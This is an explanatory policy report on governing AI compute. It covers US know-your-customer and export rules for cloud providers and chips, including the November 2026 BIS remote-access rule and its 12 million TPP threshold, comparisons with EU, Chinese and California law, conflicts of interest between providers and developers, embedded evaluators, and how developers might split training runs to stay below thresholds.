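In the first US order on the subject, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order addressed hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers would rent US servers for an attack, then move to other servers and destroy the evidence before investigators could obtain it.

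President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended this approach to AI with the reports on foreign customers and large training runs described earlier. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to tell the government its location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s working with 16-bit numbers. This duty applied to companies that used their chips in-house as well as those that rented them out.

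In January 2024 BIS published a draft rule to carry out both orders. It would have required every US provider of infrastructure as a service to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify the customer's beneficial owners. Providers would have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, certify their own compliance every year, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the Commerce Department order providers to restrict accounts belonging to particular foreigners or in particular countries.

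Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the draft was far too broad. It required identity checks for rentals of any size, so providers would have had to check a student in Brazil renting one small server as well as a laboratory renting 20,000 chips. They would also have had to question Americans to find out which customers were foreign. Critics doubted that the checks would stop many hackers, who can use stolen identities, and warned that honest foreign customers would move to providers in other countries.

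A compute threshold for identity checks, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would have answered most of these objections as far as AI is concerned. Stolen identities are also less useful to someone who needs thousands of chips for months than to a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon. But the threshold would not have fixed the duty to report AI training, because that duty depended on what a model might be able to do. A provider generally can't observe this, and the developer may not know it until training ends.

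Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. His own order from 2021 still seems to be in force, but it only instructs the Commerce Department to write rules, and the department does not appear to have finished them. Neither order currently requires anything of compute providers.

### Two export rules

Five days before the revocation, the outgoing administration had published a much more ambitious rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries could generally have bought as many chips as they liked, while BIS would normally have refused exports to 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Every other country would have had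 a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed), equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. A cloud provider could have been guilty of aiding and abetting if a customer trained such a model on its machines and exported it without a licence. BIS therefore expected providers to ask customers whether they intended to export the model, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. Companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

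A narrower rule from January 2026 still seems to be in force. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application to export certain chips to China and Macau on its merits, instead of starting from a presumption of denial. One condition is that the buyer will rigorously screen its remote users and keep out those whom US rules prohibit. The applicant must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test it to confirm that the chips match the application.

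The January rule makes "know your customer" checks a condition of some chip sales. But the company doing the checks may be a data centre operator in China. It has little reason to turn away a Chinese customer because the US government objects to that customer, and US officials would find it hard to inspect the results of the checks.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best US chips could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. An October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not explicitly mention cloud services.

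BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this trade. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to BIS's press release (2026). The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout because a presidential order now requires it.

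The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a group of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the ultimate parent's location counts, a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through its subsidiary in Singapore.

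On this wording, the licence requirement depends on whom the data centre serves, not on who will use the chips being shipped. If a data centre in Norway already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, a supplier would apparently need a licence to send it additional advanced chips, even if those chips were for a Norwegian customer.

The data centre may also need its own licence. Suppose it bought 5,000 H100s for European customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips would not move or change owner, but BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires permission just as a shipment would. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that foreign data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

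Section 744.24 does not apply to data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. According to National Law Review, its text does not cover computing power rented from a US facility. The unfinished 2024 rule would have covered those facilities. A Chinese company that wants to rent 10,000 H100s may currently face fewer formal obstacles in Virginia than in Norway, unless a sanction or other restriction names it.

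### How much is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. A provider can therefore apply the threshold without knowing which number format the customer uses.

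A customer exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s (12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96). It takes fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough, so four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks would exceed the threshold.

If the 758 H100s run for 90 days at 34% utilisation, the rate that Heim and colleagues assumed, they perform

758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

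This is a fifth of the EU's threshold for extra requirements and a fiftieth of the 10^26 in Biden's order. The same chips would need about 15 months to reach 10^25. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 90 days would cost about $3.3 million, whereas Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to start at around $50 million. The rule will therefore apply to many customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, though they could fine-tune one or run it for many users.

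The AI Diffusion Rule let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the old allowance applied to shipments and the new threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre provides.

The threshold also measures capacity rather than work done, and seems to have no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, though it performs only about 2 × 10^22 operations. A company that rents 700 for a year performs more than 300 times as many operations but stays below the threshold. Capacity is easy to check before a contract starts, which suits an export licence, but it is a poor measure of what a customer could have trained.

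Splitting chips between buildings does not keep a customer below the threshold if the buildings are "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system, even if their only connection is digital. It is less clear whether a provider has to add different customers' chips together, though a cautious one would. Three unrelated Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each would be well below the threshold separately, at 4.7 million TPP each, but above it together, at 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the question as unresolved and advises companies to document how they do the calculation.

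### What a supplier has to ask

The licence requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier could otherwise protect itself by asking no questions, so BIS has made it risky for suppliers to remain ignorant.

Before a supplier sells chips to a foreign data centre, BIS expects it to find out how the data centre checks its own customers. The supplier must learn whether those checks cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country, keep the information, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS regards this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knew about a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

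The questions cover more than the licence requirement does. A French company with a 5% Chinese investor would not be a restricted company on that basis, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. The data centre should still record the investor, because someone has to judge whether the stake gives real control. Holland & Knight reads the rule as extending the definition of an ultimate parent from ownership to control.

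The data centre may also need to know about its customers' customers. The rule applies if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or merely provides models to one. If a French developer rents 5,000 chips and sells its chatbot to a Chinese retailer, it is hard to say how many of those chips would count towards the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres will have to change their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to change their own contracts too.

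After the sale, a supplier that ships chips without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need permission to switch them to a restricted use later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have also asked data-centre clients in Southeast Asia who uses their chips and whether they comply with the new rule, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Data centres may find such questions harder to ignore from a lender than from a supplier.

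### Existing customers, recommendations and risky countries

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a data centre must have obtained the licence by then, not merely applied for it, so whether it meets the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. The rule does not define "significant volume" here, though BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which would presumably make it harder to buy more chips.

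A data centre can provide restricted companies with any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems" without a licence, as long as BIS receives a report. Such systems include the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos in an app. The chips must be used only for this purpose, and the exclusion does not cover systems that generate new content.

This requires the kind of check that providers find hardest. A customer trains a recommender system on many chips and then runs it for the public, so to the provider it may look much like a language model. None of the classification studies described earlier tested whether a provider could tell the two apart on a large cluster. If the provider relies on the customer's word, a Chinese social media company could rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a chatbot.

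The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom and where, and how powerful the chips were. Holland & Knight also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates with an exception for preapproved companies, which BIS leaves out of its own summary of the rule.

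BIS will judge applications for the five countries case by case and consider how well each government enforces export controls. It also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has already advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

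### Does BIS have the authority?

In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Cloud companies relied on that advice for years.

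BIS seemed to think it needed a new law to regulate remote access. WilmerHale reports that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If it has not passed when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

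BIS has strong legal authority to restrict new shipments. It has long required licences for otherwise harmless goods that an exporter knows will go into a weapons programme, and section 744.24 similarly controls hardware according to its intended use. Its case for authority over chips already abroad is weaker but still reasonable, because the export regulations count a change in how someone uses an item as an in-country transfer.

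The 90-day requirement is much harder to justify. A data centre that keeps serving a Chinese customer it has had since 2024 isn't shipping anything or changing what it does. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a data centre would break by continuing without a licence. BIS can probably still get operators that need new chips to comply, since it decides whether to license those chips.

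BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. It now reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as covering any data centre where a restricted company had remote use of more than half of the total computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", as quoted by Holland & Knight. The table shows how the two tests would apply to data centres that rent H100s to one Chinese company.

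| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to the Chinese company | Share | TPP rented | Licence under the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 100% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 37.5% | 23.7 million | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 2,500 | 62.5% | 39.6 million | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia reportedly requires partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. A data centre that meets this condition would pass the older test, but not necessarily the new one.

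Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable. A company accused of breaking the 2023 rule could reply that the rule did not mention remote users and that BIS's published advice suggested it did not cover them, which seems a strong defence. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the statute that companies normally use to challenge regulations in court, so judges may not consider the question until BIS tries to punish somebody. Meanwhile, a company has to decide whether to report conduct that may have been legal but that BIS considers a violation.

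### Europe, China and California

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model or puts it on the market, not the one that owns the machines. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document how much compute it used. The Commission can ask the developer for more information, but the act does not require data centres to confirm the figures. The security and energy-reporting duties of European data centres, described earlier, would not reveal that a developer had failed to notify the Commission.

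China requires much more of its cloud companies, though mainly to control fraud and online activity. Its Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of 2022 requires them to obtain customers' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't provide theirs. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and help the police. These duties have no compute threshold, so China already has the universal identity check that critics of the 2024 US draft feared. But its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and don't require chip owners to report large training runs.

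California's SB 1047 was the proposal closest to Heim and colleagues' scheme. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Most of the bill was about developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a large computing cluster, defined using the same threshold of 10^20 operations per second as Biden's order.

Each time a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. A covered model was initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to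 promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run models.

These duties applied to American and foreign customers alike. The bill's definition of a cluster was less well chosen, because an operator might have hosted a covered model without owning a covered cluster. About 38,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, but their speed with 16-bit numbers is less than 40% of what the bill required.

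Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. It has no equivalent of the vetoed bill's duties on cluster operators.

### Which of the four roles does the law fill?

The table sorts these measures by the roles Heim and colleagues proposed. A dash means the measure gives compute providers no significant duty of that kind.

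| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Securer | Record keeper | Verifier | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023: cluster reports | Revoked | – | Report location and power of large clusters | – | – |
| US draft rule of 2024 | Apparently never finished | – | Identity of foreign customers; reports on large training runs | Check foreign customers and their owners | Restrict accounts when ordered |
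| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Mostly rescinded, never enforced | Security conditions for some approved data centres | – | Ask whether a customer will export a model | Get a licence where required |
| US rule of January 2026 | Apparently in force | – | List of certain remote users | Screen remote users | Keep out prohibited users |
| US rule of November 2026 | In force | – | Records of customer checks | Check ownership, customers' customers and recommender use | Refuse restricted access without a licence |
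| EU law | In force | General cybersecurity duties | Energy reports | – | – |
| Chinese law | In force | General cybersecurity duties | Customer identity and network logs | Check identity | Refuse unidentified customers |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | – | Customer records for seven years | Check identity and purpose | Be able to shut down a customer |

No AI-specific law still in force requires compute providers to act as securers. The AI Diffusion Rule attached security conditions to some data centres' permission to import chips, but those conditions ended with the rule. A provider in the United States may have to meet strict security standards to host government files, but no federal rule requires it to meet those standards to host a frontier model's weights.

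US law imposes the other three roles almost only when foreign customers use foreign data centres. A data centre in Brazil that wants to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese retailer must find out who owns the retailer and check what the chips will be used for. It also needs a licence unless the chips will be used only to make recommendations. A provider in Texas that rents 100,000 H100s to an American developer has no comparable federal duty to check who owns the developer, record how much compute it uses or tell anyone that it has started to train a model.

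## Who checks the provider when it is also the developer or its investor?

Congress could give that Texas provider the missing duties, but they would work best if the provider had nothing to gain from its customer's success, and few large providers are in that position. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that many leading developers either built their own data centres or had close financial ties to the companies that did. Those ties have multiplied since.

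### Who owns what

The table covers five US developers and one Chinese developer. The stakes listed come from company announcements and court filings. Private companies disclose their shareholders irregularly, so some figures date from 2024 or 2025, and later funding rounds will have changed them.

| Developer | Whose data centres it trains in | Who holds shares in whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025; Amazon and Nvidia agreed to invest in early 2026; OpenAI received CoreWeave shares in 2025 |
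| Anthropic | Mostly rented, chiefly from Google and Amazon | Google held about 14% in early 2025; Amazon had invested $8 billion; Microsoft and Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $15 billion between them |
| Google | Its own | Owns Google DeepMind outright; holds shares in Anthropic; bought shares in SpaceX in 2015 |
| Meta | Mostly its own, with some rented or shared | Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes |
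| xAI | Mostly its own | Part of SpaceX; Nvidia invested shortly before the merger |
| Alibaba | Its own, which also serve its cloud customers | Bought about 36% of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, by early 2024 |

Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it. As a shareholder, Google would lose if a regulator stopped one of Anthropic's training runs, but as a competitor it might gain. A regulator would therefore have reason to doubt Google both when it accuses Anthropic of breaking the rules and when it reports nothing.

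Oracle comes closest to being an independent provider, since it isn't known to own a significant part of OpenAI. But it may still depend on OpenAI as a customer, because OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years.

Some outside owners know too little to act as intermediaries. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, took an 80% stake. Meta builds and runs the site and leases it from the venture. The funds' stake gives them no particular insight into what Meta computes there.

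### What a provider loses by reporting

Suppose a provider owns 25% of a developer worth $400 billion and rents it 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The provider discovers that the developer has started a large training run without telling the regulator. If the provider reports this and the regulator shuts down the chips for 30 days, the provider loses $28.8 million in rent. If the news also lowers the developer's value by 1%, the provider's stake loses $1 billion in value.

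The provider might stay silent and risk a fine. Let C be the cost of reporting, q the chance that somebody discovers the silence, and F the fine. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

q × F > C.

With C at about $1.03 billion and a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $5.1 billion, which is more than the $3.1 billion TD Bank faced in penalties. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a fine of about $1.3 billion would be enough.

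These figures are invented, but the real sums are of a similar kind. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts.

A developer that owns its machines has no outside provider to report it. xAI, for example, both trains its models and keeps the records of which chips it used to train them. A regulator could compare the developer's account with the provider's records, but a match would prove very little because the same management is responsible for both.

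### Would a close partner do the job better?

A provider that has invested in a developer often knows far more about it than one that only rents it computing power. US competition officials reported in January 2025 that partnerships with AI developers gave some cloud companies access to the developers' sensitive technical and business information. Such a provider might recognise a suspicious training run without a classifier. It also has a reputation to lose, since governments and hospitals might leave a cloud company that knowingly hosted a dangerous model.

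Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the board had approved it. The test was small, and nobody has shown that it did any harm, but Microsoft was supposed to be a check and had skipped the procedure. The public learned of this from a former OpenAI employee who spoke to the New York Times, after which Microsoft acknowledged it in 2024.

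Reputation is a strong incentive only when people are likely to find out what a provider has done. It can also discourage reporting, because a provider known for reporting its customers may lose some of them to a rival. A regulator could still use what the partner knows by requiring it to answer specific questions, with penalties for false answers, instead of waiting for it to volunteer information.

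### What could keep a provider honest

Heim and colleagues accept that providers themselves need regulating. They think the incentive to collude on false reports is strongest when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners. Some of their suggestions would be much harder to carry out than others.

A government could license providers, as some governments license water and energy companies. Licensing would require a law, published conditions and a regulator with enough staff to examine applicants. It would also require penalties short of revocation, because a government is unlikely to close a cloud company on which thousands of hospitals and shops depend. A one-year ban on hosting frontier training, or a ban on buying additional advanced chips, would be a more credible threat.

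Spot checks require a right to enter without notice and inspectors who can understand the records they find. Suppose a provider has 50 large clusters and has mislabelled the work on two. Inspectors who examine ten clusters at random have about a 36% chance of picking at least one of the two. If the mislabelling continues and they make four inspections in a year, each of a new random ten, the chance rises to about 84%. The inspectors also need original measurements from the machines, not only the provider's summary.

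Regulators can also compare chip sales with declared clusters, which would help most when a company does its computing in-house. Say a chip maker has sold a company 120,000 H100s. The company declares clusters with 95,000 and can show that 5,000 are spares or broken. The 20,000 unaccounted for could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, five times the EU's threshold. To make the comparison, regulators need sales figures from the chip maker, ideally through a chip registry. Companies must also have a legal duty to declare their clusters, which US companies no longer have.

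Nvidia has a conflict of interest as a source of chip counts, because it has invested in several of the developers that use its chips. Google designs its own accelerators, so a regulator would have to ask the foundry how many it made. The provider would still have to explain any gap between its own count and the chip supplier's, even if the supplier isn't independent.

Employees can reveal things that inspectors would miss, such as the gift-card scheme that a manager at TD Bank noticed. A useful whistleblower program needs a confidential channel to the regulator, protection against dismissal and lawsuits, and preferably a reward. US anti-money-laundering law offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but it generally would not cover a technician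 at a separate cloud company. The program also needs a rule whose violations employees can report, such as a duty to declare large training runs.

Separation rules would limit the ties between providers and developers, for example by capping the stake a provider may hold in a frontier developer it serves. Existing competition law is poorly suited to this. In March 2025 the UK's competition authority closed its merger inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after finding that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI but did not control it. Yet material influence and a large shareholding are enough to cast doubt on a provider's reports about a developer, even without control.

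Separation would also deprive developers of a source of cash and chips, because cloud companies often invest in them on condition that they spend much of the money on the investor's machines. Splitting Google DeepMind from Google's data centres would be a far larger step than selling shares in a developer. For companies like Google, direct inspection looks more realistic. The government would place staff inside the company, with access to the systems that allocate chips between projects. It would have to pay them well enough to keep them, and stop them from taking trade secrets to competitors or jobs with the company they had inspected.

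### When shops wanted to own banks

US law has generally kept banks and commercial companies apart since 1956, partly because a bank owned by a manufacturer may lend too freely to its parent and refuse credit to the parent's competitors. Industrial banks are an exception, though most states don't charter them. A commercial company can own one without the supervision that bank owners usually face.

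In 2005 Walmart applied to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance for an industrial bank in Utah. It said it wanted the bank mainly to process card payments more cheaply. Thousands of people and organisations objected, and many feared that Walmart would eventually use the bank against local shops and lenders. The FDIC stopped deciding on such applications in 2006, and Walmart withdrew its application in 2007.

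The FDIC later chose conditions over a ban. Under a rule it adopted in December 2020, the parent of a newly approved industrial bank must submit to FDIC examination, report every year on its activities, and fill fewer than half the seats on the bank's board. Older rules generally limit a bank's loans and similar dealings with any one affiliate to 10% of the bank's capital, and require terms at least as favourable to the bank as it would get from an unrelated company.

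A 10% limit makes no sense for a company that builds data centres to train its own models, but the other conditions are easier to apply. A regulator could require Google or xAI to keep records on its AI laboratory as if it were an outside customer, including a written request for each large block of chips, a stated purpose and a monthly statement of use. Whoever signed the statements should not report to the head of the laboratory. Inspectors could then compare the documents with the machines, and would know who had signed any false statement.

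The FDIC could impose conditions because most banks can't do business without deposit insurance. A US compute provider needs no comparable approval to host a frontier model, so a government would first have to require one, perhaps a licence.

### The outside checks promised in September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry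 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other promises, each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether its safety controls worked. The accord is voluntary. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, so signing it would have given Microsoft and Amazon no new duties as compute providers to other developers.

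In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with METR and three other assessors. Blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

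| Check | What the outsiders examine | What they can publish | Compute records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with the exceptions above | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can publicly question | Access seems possible, but no stated duty to check them |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Model checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires | Apollo Research, one of the four, will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Not on the published list of examples |
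| External auditor under the accord | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work | No stated right to publish | Not mentioned |

As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord's clauses are about what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An auditor could fulfil them without asking how many chips a company has.

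Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what the company can't publish for commercial reasons, and says that evaluators get deep access to its information instead. METR may therefore be able to see how much compute a training run used. Anthropic has not said that METR will check those figures against bills from Anthropic's compute providers.

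The same post says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, Amazon and Google could not evaluate Anthropic, though they are the two companies best placed to say how much compute it uses.

The evaluators' independence has limits too, because the developers choose them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites an October Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks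 have whole teams of resident examiners.

In November Amodei called for legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the proposal as an early outline. If lawmakers set such a limit partly in terms of compute, the evaluators would need reliable records of compute use.

Anthropic could supply some of these records without waiting for a law, by authorising Google and Amazon to send METR its usage totals directly. METR could then look for computing that didn't match any project it had seen. Google and Amazon would still have a reason to help hide something, because they own shares in Anthropic, but they would have to falsify a record, which is riskier than saying nothing. An evaluator at xAI would have no outside provider's billing records for most of the machines, and would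 have to start from chip deliveries and electricity meter readings.

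## Can a customer escape by splitting the work, needing less compute or moving abroad?

Even an honest provider sees only the work on its own machines. A customer could split a training run between several providers so that no provider's share is large enough to report. It could also train an equally capable model with less compute, or rent chips in a country with looser rules.

### Splitting a run between providers

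Developers already spread training over several data centres for ordinary reasons, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. Heim and colleagues think a provider that owns all the data centres can detect such a run fairly easily by adding up its own records. Nobody holds all the records if the data centres belong to several providers.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-placed threshold would make splitting the work impractical. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much training compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above the largest existing models, a developer training the next generation could stay below it only by using more than ten providers. Few companies could supply enough chips, and the developer would have to use all those providers without anyone noticing.

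The number of providers needed is the first whole number above the size of the run divided by the threshold. The table assumes equal shares, a 90-day run on Nvidia H100s and 34% utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

| Size of run (operations) | Threshold | Providers needed | H100s from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 11 | 35,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^25 | 101 | 3,800 |
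| 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3 | 2,500 |

The top row is the case Heim and colleagues had in mind. Their argument is weaker for a threshold that developers have already passed, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, which more than 30 models had exceeded by mid-2025 according to Epoch AI. A developer of the very largest models would have to split a run among about a hundred providers to keep each share below that threshold. A run of roughly GPT-4's size would need only three, and many specialised AI clouds could supply 2,500 H100s.

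A new model doesn't always take ten times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A developer that needs only 50% more compute than the threshold can stay below it at each provider by splitting the work between two.

Some developers may fall below a threshold at each provider without meaning to. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several companies because no single one has enough chips for them. Under the EU's AI Act, such a developer must still notify the Commission, because its duty depends on the model's total compute. But if it doesn't, each of its providers may have too little information to notice.

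The US rule of November 2026 partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. But an operator can only add up the computing power it knows about, and its competitors have no obvious reason to tell it what they rent to the same customer.

### Training over the internet

In newer training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so the chips don't all have to exchange results after every step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that found large-scale training could work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines.

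In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in several countries. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The project shows that developers can train a language model over ordinary internet connections, but it was tiny by frontier standards. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and INTELLECT-1 learned from about a trillion tokens, so it needed

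6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations.

This is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than 8,000 times as much.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. It warns that if they do, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training from its physical signs. Regulators can't rely on limits on link speed between chips to prevent this, because the new methods need so little bandwidth. *Where the Chips Fall*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that the first US chip controls of 2022 put too much weight on link speed. Manufacturers could understate it or sell chips whose link speed buyers could change later.

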